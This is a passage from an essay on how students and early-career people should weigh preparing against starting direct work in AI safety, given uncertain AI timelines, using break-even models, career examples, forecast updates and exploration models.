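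How long to prepare also depends on the kind of work. 80,000 Hours suggests that communicators and movement builders have more reason to start early, because their results compound. Someone who brings ten people into the field a year earlier gains an extra year of work from each of them. For research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), it thinks the total amount of work done before AGI arrives matters most, so a late start matters less if the researcher makes up for it.

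### The older model: returns, growth and opportunities

Before AI dominated its advice, 80,000 Hours took a different approach to the question in *Should you wait to make a difference?*, using a model it credited to Paul Christiano, who later became well known as an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had worked out the argument for donors in *Giving now vs later*.

Christiano argued that a gift to very poor people grows faster than the donor's investments only for a while. He was answering a popular argument for giving early, which is that money in the stock market earns about 5% a year after inflation, while very poor people can earn upwards of 20% on what they receive. As the recipients spend and trade, the benefits spread to more and more people, and eventually the gift grows no faster than the world economy. The donor therefore gets a one-off multiplier. If a gift grows five percentage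 points faster than the economy for 15 years, its effect roughly doubles, but a gift made next year could double in the same way.

The model has three quantities. The first, *r*, is the return on keeping a resource and investing it for a year. The second, *g*, is the growth rate of the world, or of whatever in it is valuable. The third, *m*, is the multiplier that the best available opportunity offers. A unit spent now is worth *m*₁ and has a year to grow at rate *g*, while a unit invested for a year and then spent is worth (1 + *r*) × *m*₂. Waiting is better if

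(1 + *r*) × *m*₂ > (1 + *g*) × *m*₁.

With an illustrative return of 10%, growth of 2% and no change in opportunities, waiting a year is better than acting now, by 1.10 to 1.02. Opportunities would have to get more than 7% worse during that year to reverse the result.

80,000 Hours put *g* at a couple of per cent, since Western economies grew by 1.9% a year during the twentieth century and the world economy had never grown much faster than 4%. It put the return on an undergraduate degree at 10–15%, and had seen several people almost double their income in under a year by learning to program. It assumed that *m* was roughly constant, and if anything rising, because young people learn quickly where they can do good and research on the subject was new. It concluded that most people should mainly invest in themselves early on and use immediate impact as a tie-breaker. On the path it called common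 sense, people build skills and resources from 18 until somewhere between 30 and 50.

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the interest on savings is rarely higher than world economic growth, which the commenter put at about 3%. The objection is fair for money in a bank account, but less so for shares. It only slightly weakens the argument as applied to careers, because the returns to early training are much higher than interest rates.

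The career version has a different weakness, because *r* already depends on a time horizon. A 12% return on a year of study means, roughly, that giving up one year's output adds 12% to output in each of the next forty years. If only the next four years count, the student gets back less than half of what she gave up. The older article noted that someone who learns to program at 64 has only a year to use it. A 22-year-old who expects AI to make her work irrelevant by 27 is in a similar position, so the returns economists measure over whole working lives don't apply to her.

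The other premises also changed when AI became the main concern. The article started from the view that strong reasons are needed to think the present is unusual. 80,000 Hours now takes seriously the possibility that AI will soon create opportunities that won't come again, in which case *m* could rise steeply for a few years and then collapse. The older article already contained part of this idea. It said that returns might be increasing for people who care mainly about the long-run future, because technology gives humanity more power over its direction.

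Economic growth now matters less to this calculation because preventing a catastrophe protects the whole future, however large the economy is at the time. A year's delay therefore does not reduce the benefits by a year's growth. Timing matters because the work has to come before the danger. The return on training now depends much more on whether AI can replace the skill, as Todd argued in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025). Learning to program, the older article's most impressive example, is now a less safe choice.

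One part of the older model still applies. People who coordinate with others should consider how the whole group divides its effort between now and later. If the best split were 80% saved and 20% spent, and everyone else were saving 90%, a newcomer should spend, even though she agrees that most resources should be saved. Adekoya and colleagues report that in a 2020 survey of effective altruists, about twice as many people were prioritising career capital as immediate impact. They also quote Todd's guess that the community was using only 1–2% of the present value of its members' labour. He thought this could be an argument for shifting somewhat towards immediate work, but not for passing up training that would raise a young person's lifetime impact. Both figures cover effective altruism in general and are several years old, so the student can't tell from them how people in AI safety divide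 their time now.

### Are the first years of direct work worth little?

The best-known case for working elsewhere first is Richard Ngo's 2019 post *The career and the community*. Ngo, who worked in AI safety, pointed out that his argument relied heavily on several assumptions he had not justified much, which makes its weak points easy to find.

He assumes that people's work in their first few years is generally much less valuable than what they can do later. He guesses that in many cases someone who returns after time outside the field could be more than ten times as valuable as the same person straight from university, though he says he is very uncertain. When hardly anyone worked on these problems, a beginner could pick up easy and valuable tasks, but he thinks hundreds of people have since taken them. New graduates also take up their supervisors' time.

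The tenfold figure does not by itself favour a detour, even if it is right and two years of early work are worth only a fifth of one later year. If the student would have become ten times as valuable by staying in the field, then by leaving for two years she loses two years at the end of her career, each worth ten early years. And if every newcomer needs a year to settle in, she will need much of that year whenever she arrives. Ngo's argument therefore also requires that people grow faster outside the field.

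He gives three reasons for this. He thinks almost all the best mentors for most skills work outside effective altruism, whose members are young. A future researcher might learn most from a professor who is good at supervising, and a future operations manager from a founder who has built several companies. People in outside jobs can also take more risks, because success there is not their final aim. Finally, they make contacts the field doesn't already have. He says contacts within the field become less useful once a person can reach most people in it through a mutual acquaintance.

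The skills then have to transfer to later work. Ngo thinks leading one team is good practice for leading most others, and that a PhD teaches people how to do research more than it teaches them a topic. To show the value of contacts and credentials, he cites CSET, a Washington think tank on security and technology, whose staff he valued for their networks and familiarity with American politics. Few people acquire these at a small AI safety nonprofit.

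Finally, the student must still want to return, and there must be a job for her when she does. Ngo predicted that the number of such jobs would grow fairly fast, and even faster if candidates needed no supervision. MATS's finding that employers lack senior people suggests he was right about the demand. But he was thinking of an absence of a few years, possibly decades, and the student may not have decades.

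80,000 Hours' *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths* disputes the claim that people grow faster in consulting. It compares working at a top consulting firm with working at a good nonprofit on a pressing problem, which many people consider the worst kind of direct work for career capital. Consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, while junior nonprofit staff often manage volunteers or freelancers early on. Consultants mostly meet other consultants and people in the industries they advise. For someone entering AI policy, a year at a specialist research centre may impress employers more than a year in a corporate job. The article acknowledges that consultancies have larger training budgets and more practised mentoring, but concludes that consulting is clearly better only for savings, and that even then people often saved less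 than they had hoped because their colleagues spent so freely.

80,000 Hours has some informal evidence from seven years of watching a number of people take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to work on the problems it cares about. Most did not seem to have gained obviously more useful skills than people who had worked on those problems throughout, or to have advanced further than they otherwise would have, but they did not seem clearly worse off either. Lewis Bollard, who spent a year at the consultancy Bain before working on animal welfare at Open Philanthropy, said he had learned mostly about particular business sectors and described the job as something of a cop-out.

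These are impressions from an organisation that had already decided it had oversold consulting, and the two groups may have differed from the start. But the reply weakens the part of Ngo's argument that most needs support. If people learn about equally well on both paths, *b* − *c* is close to zero and no horizon is long enough to justify the detour. 80,000 Hours makes the same point about two years at Deloitte, which it thinks are worthwhile only if they lead to a significantly more senior nonprofit job.

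The two sides agree more than this suggests. Ngo accepts that people who fit the work very well and learn quickly should probably start it right away, and 80,000 Hours accepts that consulting is sometimes the best choice, perhaps for one in ten of the people who could get such a job. Ngo also names a leading think tank as an example of a good outside job, and 80,000 Hours lists a research post at a top think tank, under a good mentor, among its direct routes into policy, so both would send the student to a good mentor at a think tank. They would disagree more about an ordinary corporate job that teaches her well but has nothing to do with AI.

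Her instincts about such a job may mislead her, according to an early post on 80,000 Hours' site. A conventional career has clear next steps and needs no explaining to relatives, so it can seem to offer better career capital than it does. The post also argues that people get noticed for unusual achievements, which are easier to come by in a neglected area than in a large firm full of talented graduates. It acknowledges that overconfidence pushes some people the other way.

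### Four careers

Four stories in 80,000 Hours' guide give concrete examples of these quantities. They illustrate the guide's argument but can't prove it, because nobody can observe the career each person would have had otherwise.

Kate's detour into the corporate sector was useful because her growth at the nonprofit had nearly stopped, so almost anything she learned was more than she would have gained by staying. If she had, say, forty working years left and spent three of them there, the detour needed to make her only about 8% more productive afterward to break even. With five years left, it would have needed to make her 150% more productive. She believes she should have started in the corporate sector, but that may be right only for people who expect long careers.

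Lauren Kuhns's psychology PhD is the example of wasted preparation. It did little to help her get the jobs she wanted, so its *b* was close to zero, and no career would have been long enough to make up for the time it took. A longer career would only have made the lost years a smaller share of the total. The guide recommends asking people a few steps ahead how a newcomer could reach their position fastest. If the people doing the jobs she wanted had no doctorates, a few conversations might have saved her several years.

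Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19 and the oversight of risky virus research. She did this without taking a policy degree, which 80,000 Hours says people in her position often wrongly think they need. 80,000 Hours thinks that people with a graduate degree or long work experience can usually make such a move after several months of targeted reading and networking. Her route was short if counted from when she changed direction, but her eight years in hospitals may well have been part of what she had to offer.

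Daniel Ziegler spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's safety team. Over a five-year horizon, that preparation breaks even if it raises his output by only about 2.4%. But the guide describes him as someone fresh out of college who knew how to code, which leaves out much of the background he gave Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had studied computer science at MIT and done strong undergraduate research there, helping to prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data. He then began a machine learning PhD at Stanford but left after two weeks, partly because he had a lot to catch up on and no research plan he believed in. After that, he took a couple of months to think and helped a little with a project at a Berkeley centre for AI safety research.

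He and a housemate only then began working through a list of about fifty papers on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. They read one or two a day and rebuilt a handful of the systems in them. He sometimes coded for twelve hours a day. He received offers from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety organisation.

The alternative was a doctorate that might have taken six years. If it helped only after he finished, it would have needed to make him 43% more productive than he is now to break even over twenty years, and it could not have broken even over five. A doctorate that produces useful safety research from its second year sacrifices much less work than this formula suggests. He had hoped to do such research along the way, but he doubted that he would have produced any that early.

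Catherine Olsson, who had also left a PhD and appeared on the same episode, told listeners that the path might be shorter than they thought, "at least right now, in 2018". Some teams then had work ready for any good software engineer, and she advised people to apply for the job they wanted if they hadn't yet. Applying is still an easy way for the student to find out whether she needs the preparation at all. But employers now have plenty of promising juniors to choose from, and someone who copied only Ziegler's six weeks would be leaving out the years before them, which are harder to copy.

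## Choosing under uncertain AI timelines

The break-even rule requires a time horizon. For someone who works on AI, that horizon depends mainly on when *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Estimates of how long that will take are called *AI timelines*. They have shortened a great deal since people first used them to plan careers, and informed people still disagree about them by a decade or more.

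### Five reasons why timing matters

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave five reasons why an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than in another. Only one of them, *nearsightedness*, favours waiting, because people see distant dangers poorly and early work on them is often wasted. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then finds that another risk was more important, that policy work would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

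The other four favour starting early, at least for some kinds of work. *Course setting* means checking whether a field is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not, which is worth more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* includes education, better organisation and political influence, all of which last longer if acquired early. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later, mostly by recruiting. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could easily produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. *Serial depth* refers to steps that must happen in order, just as builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, even with more workers. Ord was least certain about this reason because the business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years.

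Ord applied these to a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, so he recommended that people spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect for the subject or keep a young movement interested.

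Even on Ord's own schedule, the decade of preparation ended in 2024. Shorter forecasts also change the five considerations by different amounts. Nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait now that researchers can test ideas on the AI systems they are worried about, or on close predecessors. Growth also matters much less, because a group that expands by 20% a year is more than 200 times as large after thirty years, if it never runs out of recruits, but only about 2.5 times as large after five. Self-improvement has to produce its benefits sooner to be worthwhile. Course setting is still worthwhile if it is quick, but a two-year review of strategy would use up much of a five-year horizon. Serial depth becomes a stronger reason to start today if the work can be finished in time. A research programme that needs five consecutive two-year stages can't be completed in five years, so the people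 who would have worked on it should do something else.

### Ord's later view

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026. His median date for transformative AI was now 2038, but he gave about a 1 in 10 chance that it would arrive within three years and the same chance that it would take more than a century.

He argued that most people should have a similarly broad distribution, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident that their own camp is right. Many of those people are also less certain than their reputations suggest. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for expecting advanced AI soon. His forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly all intellectual work peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord calculated that this forecast implied a 28% chance of arrival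 during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. Planning only for the next term because it was the most likely would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

Ord warned against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister might hear that experts disagree and pick the most convenient date, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. People might also wait for the uncertainty to go away, but by then it will probably be too late to do much.

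His most useful example for career planning is writing a book. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to find a publisher, write it and let people read it. He also thought there was about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. Before working this out, he had believed there was no longer time to write another one.

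The calculation is slightly generous, because it counts a book as fully successful even if it comes out three months before transformative AI and has little time to influence anyone. The same reasoning applies to anything with a delayed payoff, including a doctorate, a new organisation or a long climb through the civil service. Ord's median was twelve years away, so a project that pays off in ten years would keep a little over half its value. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can remain the best even after losing that much value. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI.

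Another reason he gave for doing direct work early is that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each of them can achieve more. He thought this sometimes mattered more than the risk that a long project would finish too late. Even someone who is quite sure that AI is fifteen years away can therefore do more good by starting now.

Longer timelines also change which skills will be useful. Ord pointed out that by 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, mass unemployment, a war over Taiwan and an American president nobody has yet considered. Someone preparing for that world should put less effort into knowing today's officials and models and following daily AI news. Learning how governments draft rules would be more useful than learning the details of one bill.

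### Three scenarios and the case for urgency

Todd told Qureshi in May 2026 that he plans around three scenarios. In the first, as people at the leading AI companies expect, an AI that can do AI research arrives within a couple of years and speeds up its own improvement, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, the same sequence happens, but shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay that AI until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

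According to the transcript 80,000 Hours published, some people conclude that everyone should act as if the first scenario were true. They reason that it is the most dangerous because the world would have had the least time to prepare, that few people are ready to work on it, and that they can find something else to do later if it turns out to be false. A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay made a similar case, adding that work aimed at short timelines is usually still useful if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines tends to carry over less well.

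Todd replies that students can do very little in the first scenario. A first-year student might not have graduated by then. After ten years of working her way up in government, she might be 10 or 100 times more able to help. So he thinks young people should usually plan for somewhat later dates, while established people, who have less left to learn, can concentrate on the next few years.

Todd said the best year to aim for is when rising ability crosses falling leverage, meaning how much a given amount of skilled work can achieve. More precisely, ability multiplied by leverage is highest when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage declines. If leverage falls by 15% a year, for example, a student gains by aiming later as long as her ability grows by more than about 18% a year (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Few people improve that quickly for long. This is why Todd can favour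 medium-term plans for students and still want them to feel more urgency than ten years ago.

### The newest forecasts

Forecasts of automated AI research have moved a lot since that interview. In it, Todd said that some of the forecasters he trusted most gave it a 10% chance in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark works at Anthropic, so he can see more of the evidence than most people, but Anthropic is also trying to build such systems.

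The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published updates to its timelines through the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no further change. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. "Superhuman AI researcher" here means, roughly, automated researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive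 before 2028.

The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of estimating the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

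This is strong evidence that progress has accelerated, but weaker evidence for a particular date. The tests mostly have clear goals and checkable answers, and METR called the 80% a guess. The public version of the report also leaves out the evidence that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, which is an important step in the argument. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their own model had been so wrong. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

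Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. 80,000 Hours once used Christiano's model for timing donations to argue for patience. Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to plan on having more time than this, or to assume that everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback. Companies or governments might slow development down, and small errors in estimating an exponential trend can shift the predicted date by a lot.

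Someone's time horizon could end before AI takes over research, if companies have already made the decisions that matter, or well after it, so none of these milestones marks its end exactly. A programmer might become unnecessary years before a treaty negotiator. The student therefore has to ask which event would make the job she has in mind no longer useful, and most published forecasts are about other events.

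### Why an average horizon misleads

Using the average of such a wide range as *T* can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the student's horizon is equally likely to be 2 years or 10, and five years of preparation would triple her output. As before, a year of work at her present ability counts as 1 unit.

| | Horizon of 2 years | Horizon of 10 years | Expected value | If the horizon were exactly 6 years |
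|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare for five years | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 3 |

She will face either a short horizon, in which preparation is worthless, or a long one, in which it is worth 50% more than starting now. The average horizon is 6 years, and if she faced exactly that, preparing would be a very bad choice because she would have only one year to use it. Planning around the average understates the value of preparing because that value can't fall below zero. Once the horizon is shorter than the preparation, shortening it further doesn't make preparing any less valuable.

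This happens only if some of the possible horizons end before the preparation does. For a single year of training, she could use the average of 6 years and correctly conclude that the training has to raise her output by 20%.

The result also depends on how likely each scenario is and how valuable a year of work would be in it. Preparation stops being worthwhile if the probability of the short scenario exceeds about 71%. If the two scenarios are equally likely, preparation stops being worthwhile when a year of work is more than 2.5 times as valuable in the short scenario as in the long one, which is roughly what people who argue for urgency believe. Two people with the same timelines and training options can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much a beginner's work would help in the short scenario.

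She can raise the expected value of preparing by choosing preparation that she can leave early. If she learned after one year that the horizon was only 2 years, she could start work then and still produce 1 unit, which would raise the expected value from 7.5 to 8. The benefit would be larger if the first year had taught her something useful on its own. In practice she wouldn't get such a clear signal. The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed sharply twice in a year, and someone who changed her plans each time would struggle to complete any of them.

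### A student's calculation

A first-year university student published a similar calculation in 2026. He or she compared a sprint into technical AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps recruit others. With short timelines, the sprint would be worth 5 units and the slower path nothing. With medium timelines, the sprint would be worth only 2, because the student would have used up savings without learning much, and the slower path would be worth 50. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected values are

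sprint: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5

invest: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.

The slower path comes out well ahead. The student calculated that the sprint would be better only for someone about 91% confident in short timelines, and thought timelines were too uncertain for anyone to be that confident.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the later payoff being 50. If it is 10, the slower path has an expected value of 5 against 3.5, and the threshold falls from 91% to about 62%. Even someone who accepts 50 as the value of reaching a very influential position could be right to use 10, if they have only a 1 in 5 chance of reaching one. Most people who plan to spend ten years rising through a government do not become one of its most important officials.

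The 2 is also questionable, because someone who starts early can keep learning at work or return to university if the world carries on as usual. If the sprint were worth 5 in both cases and the later payoff were 10, the threshold would be 50%.

The threshold is *D*/(*D* + *S*), where *D* is the advantage of investing if timelines are medium and *S* is the advantage of sprinting if they are short. With the student's figures, *D* is 48 and *S* is 5. The student recommended that people repeat the exercise with their own numbers. The difference between a threshold of 91% and one of 62% matters a great deal at the moment. Someone might accept the November forecast of a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, and expect such AI to end their horizon. They should clearly invest if the threshold is 91%, but would be close to indifferent if it is 62% and they take the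 forecast's upper figure.

The student also doubted the usual emphasis on personal fit, since most skills can be learned, and thought timelines could help narrow the choice, with short ones favouring whatever skill can be used soonest and medium ones favouring foundations. A commenter who works with analytical people at various career stages disagreed. The most impressive people the commenter had known were drawn to their field and hadn't chosen it by optimising, and their interest had made them quicker to learn and less likely to burn out. If that is typical, a calculation that assigns everyone the same payoffs leaves out one of the largest differences between people.

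### Whether to do a PhD

In early 2023, Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued for putting fit first. He said the choice of a PhD depends so much on the person, the supervisor and the project that thinking about these is more useful than thinking about timelines. He was giving his own opinion, and said he had written it fairly quickly.

Lawsen began with the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for AGI was July 2027. The same forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it had in effect already arrived. Excluding that 9%, in which there was nothing left to work for, a six-year delay for a PhD would keep 41/91, or about 45%, of a career's value. The PhD would therefore be worth it if it made someone a little more than twice as effective, although many readers had taken the median date to mean that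 it was pointless. Lawsen thought such forecasts unreliable, so he flattened the distribution further.

Like Ord's book, this PhD counts as a full success if it is finished at any time before the deadline. But someone who graduates a year before AGI gets only one year of work out of it, so with short horizons the required improvement is larger than Lawsen's figure suggests.

His stronger point is that a PhD student is more like a junior researcher than someone who is still at school. He mentioned Collin Burns, who published an important paper on AI alignment in his second year. People who skip the PhD also spend their first years learning, so the real delay is much shorter than six years. Some careers also require the degree, so skipping it means choosing a different career.

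Lawsen also listed several considerations against doing a PhD. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up current models, which are harder to study at a university than inside a company. Doctoral students can't be sure of working on a relevant topic. Many jobs in the field don't need a PhD, so the student would be making a mistake if she started one without first checking whether she could get such a job now. He thought many people shouldn't do a PhD whatever their timelines, because it can be so hard on them.

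A commenter agreed with most of this but not with the conclusion, arguing that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should probably be doing PhDs than before, so each person should need a better fit to justify one. The commenter thought that advice to ignore timelines hides that change. Lawsen replied that he doubted it was sensible to allocate people by working out the right number of PhD students for a whole community. But the commenter's point doesn't depend on central planning, because if the delay is a bigger drawback than it used to be, an individual needs a larger benefit to make up for it.

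Someone who started a six-year PhD when Lawsen wrote would finish around the beginning of 2029. If Clark is right, AI research will probably have been automated by then. In that case, the PhD would have been a mistake if the student had spent those years on an unrelated topic to become qualified later, but not if it had produced useful research since 2024. A person choosing today has even more reason to judge a PhD by what it would let her do in its first two years. A good supervisor who works on AI safety could make a PhD one of the better jobs available to her.

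Building expertise in policy without a long degree may be quicker than people expect. A writer on AI policy reported in 2026 that they had seen many people go from knowing very little about a narrow topic to being leading experts on it within a year. Many of these topics are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a newcomer can read nearly everything on some of them in a few months. However, the writer was describing people who advanced unusually fast, and didn't say how many had tried.

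### Leaving university early

Some undergraduates have gone further and left before finishing their first degree. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that Alice Blair told Forbes she had worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in its AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college is a year taken out of a short career.

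The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely, because problems such as false statements and reasoning errors remained unsolved. He said this soon after GPT-5's release, and METR's findings since then make such confidence harder to justify. But even if Jurković's timelines are right, his argument is incomplete, because a year at college replaces a year of useful work only if someone would employ the student to do it.

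The productivity gain needed for finishing a degree to break even also depends on how much of the degree is left. If the horizon is again equally likely to be 2 years or 10, the student with one year to go needs a 20% gain, while a first-year student with three years to go needs 71%. If the first-year student would need a year to find a job after dropping out, the figure falls to 43%, because leaving would then be worth 5 units instead of 6.

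*Arguments for and against me dropping out* was written by a student in Atlanta who had finished one year of university and spent more and more of it organising AI safety activities. The student estimated that academic work took about 65% of their full capacity in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expected it to take about 15% in the next. Their reasons for leaving included short timelines, a disappointing computer science course, the demands of several projects at once, and the distance from Berkeley and Washington, where most people in the field work. Their reasons for staying included immaturity, existing responsibilities, and the possibility that AI safety is too hard for someone who hasn't yet studied anything in depth. The student had no definite job to go to, admitted that their belief in short timelines was not well thought out, and planned to decide by the end of the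 semester.

If classes take up only 15% of the student's effort, dropping out would free little time. Staying would teach them less than a normal year of university, but it would keep the degree within reach. A commenter suggested switching to an easier subject that might need only 15 hours a week, and called the degree insurance in case AI took longer than the student expected. This wouldn't solve the problem of living in Atlanta, and it assumes that the certificate is worth more than the education. Caplan's figures on the final year of a degree suggest that employers often do value the certificate more.

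In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a student due to graduate in 2028 was thinking about dropping out because prediction markets put AGI before or around 2030, and a PhD would take until 2031 at the earliest. One respondent strongly discouraged almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative. Another pointed out that the Metaculus question the student relied on was about whether an AI could pass a set of tests. An AI could pass them and still be unable to replace a middle manager or a plumber, so the question didn't forecast the end of ordinary careers, as the student had assumed.

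Not everyone agrees that a student needs an offer before leaving university. A commenter on *Dropping out isn't a plan* argued that most students are choosing between university and working out what to do with their lives without a timetable, rather than between university and a particular job, and that this freedom may be the main benefit of leaving. Another commenter supported people who leave because an alignment organisation wants to hire them. They also supported programmers who quit their jobs to study AI safety, since programmers can easily go back. But the same commenter thought many students with no offer, no sign of exceptional ability and no desire to start things should stay, especially if they need an American visa.

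The second commenter's distinction is more useful because it depends on facts the student can check. The ability to direct her own work is valuable, but she can test whether she has it over a summer, while still enrolled. A leave of absence, if her university allows it, would give her more time and let her return if employers still value degrees in 2029.

### Spreading people over several timelines

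Unlike an individual, a community can prepare equally well for every scenario. Suppose that 100 people are choosing between work that is useful only if AI comes soon and work that is useful only if it comes late, that the two cases are equally likely, and that the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. (The square root is an arbitrary way to model each extra person adding less than the one before.) If all 100 choose the same kind of work, the expected value is 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they split evenly, it is 0.5 × √50 + 0.5 × √50, or about 7.1.

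Even if success in the short scenario were worth twice as much as in the long one, it would still be best to divide people between the two, with 80 on short timelines and 20 on long ones. So someone can agree with every argument for urgency and still be right to spend six years on a PhD, because she may be among the 20, and the community would be worse off if she worked on short timelines instead.

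A senior official or an experienced researcher can do much more in two years than most 18-year-olds, so the division should partly follow age and experience. Ord thought that funders, career advisers and movement builders should be responsible for the overall mix, since they influence many people's choices at once. Lawsen's doubts about central allocation are reasonable, because nobody knows enough about each person's abilities to assign them a timeline. But a funder can notice when nobody is applying to do a certain kind of work.

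It is hard to say which way the current mix should shift. Ord wants governments and academics to do more about early transformative AI, but suspects that people already working on AI risk are betting on it rather than hedging. A commenter on his essay thought that most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines, and put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%. Another thought the hedging was aimed at the wrong things, and argued that more people should try to slow AI down because shorter timelines make researchers less likely to solve alignment in time. They also complained that almost none of the research on problems other than alignment explains how anyone would solve them if AI came soon.

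The survey figures give only a rough idea of what people are doing. The two-to-one preference for career capital over immediate impact in the 2020 survey of effective altruists looks like a bet on long timelines, which were then closer to what most experts expected. Many of those people have since had six years to build their career capital, and some are now the experienced staff who would be needed if timelines are short. Adekoya and colleagues suggested recruiting more people in the middle of their careers, who already have career capital. If that succeeded, it would ease the pressure on students to be useful immediately, because a nurse or a civil servant with ten years' experience is better placed to help on a short timeline than someone who has just left university to try.

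## Exploring before committing

Even if the student knew exactly how many useful years she had, she wouldn't know how good she would be at research, policy work or operations. She can find out by trying them, but that takes time away from the best path she already knows. The information she gains is worth that time only if it might change what she does next.

### Slot machines and job matches

Mathematicians study this trade-off through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull may win her money and teaches her a little about that machine. She may never discover a better machine if she always plays the one with the best record, but if she keeps sampling, she wastes pulls on machines she has good reason to think are poor. A machine she knows little about can be worth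 trying even if she expects it to pay less, because she can stay with it if it pays well and leave if it doesn't. Trying it early is better because she has longer to use what she learns.

Economists apply similar reasoning to jobs. Topel and Ward (1988), in *Job Mobility and the Careers of Young Men*, summarise a model that Boyan Jovanovic published in 1979. In the model, workers can't tell in advance how well a job will suit them, and they learn by seeing how productive they are. Those in poor matches leave, while those who stay have learned that the job suits them and become less and less likely to leave. In the first months, though, the chance of leaving may rise, because it is worth staying long enough to find out how good the match is. If workers know nothing about new jobs beforehand, a person's seventh job is no more likely to last than the first.

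A career differs from both models. Slot machines don't pay better with practice, but people improve at their work, so whenever the student tries a new path, she misses some practice on another. The gambler can return to an old machine at any time, but the student's old employer may have filled her job. AI is also changing what each path yields while she explores. But she can ask people who already do the work, which the gambler can't. Jovanovic's workers can see how productive they are, while someone trying to prevent a catastrophe can rarely see whether her work made it less likely, so trying a path teaches her more about her fit than about her impact.

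In a model that Prasad describes, people discover their talents either by trying different kinds of work or by repeating one kind. If talents follow a symmetrical bell curve, trying different kinds is efficient, however well the first attempt went. Specialising can be worthwhile if the work also builds skill, or if talents follow some other distribution.

### A worked test

Suppose, for illustration, that the student knows one path would yield 1 unit of impact a year. An untried path would yield 2 a year with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and she would have to work in it for a year to find out which. It yields 0.4 a year on average, so if she had to choose once and for all she should ignore it. But she can go back. If the new path is good, she stays and produces 2*T* units over a horizon of *T* years. If it is bad, she loses a year and produces *T* − 1 on the path she already knew.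 The expected total is

0.2 × 2*T* + 0.8 × (*T* − 1) = 1.2*T* − 0.8,

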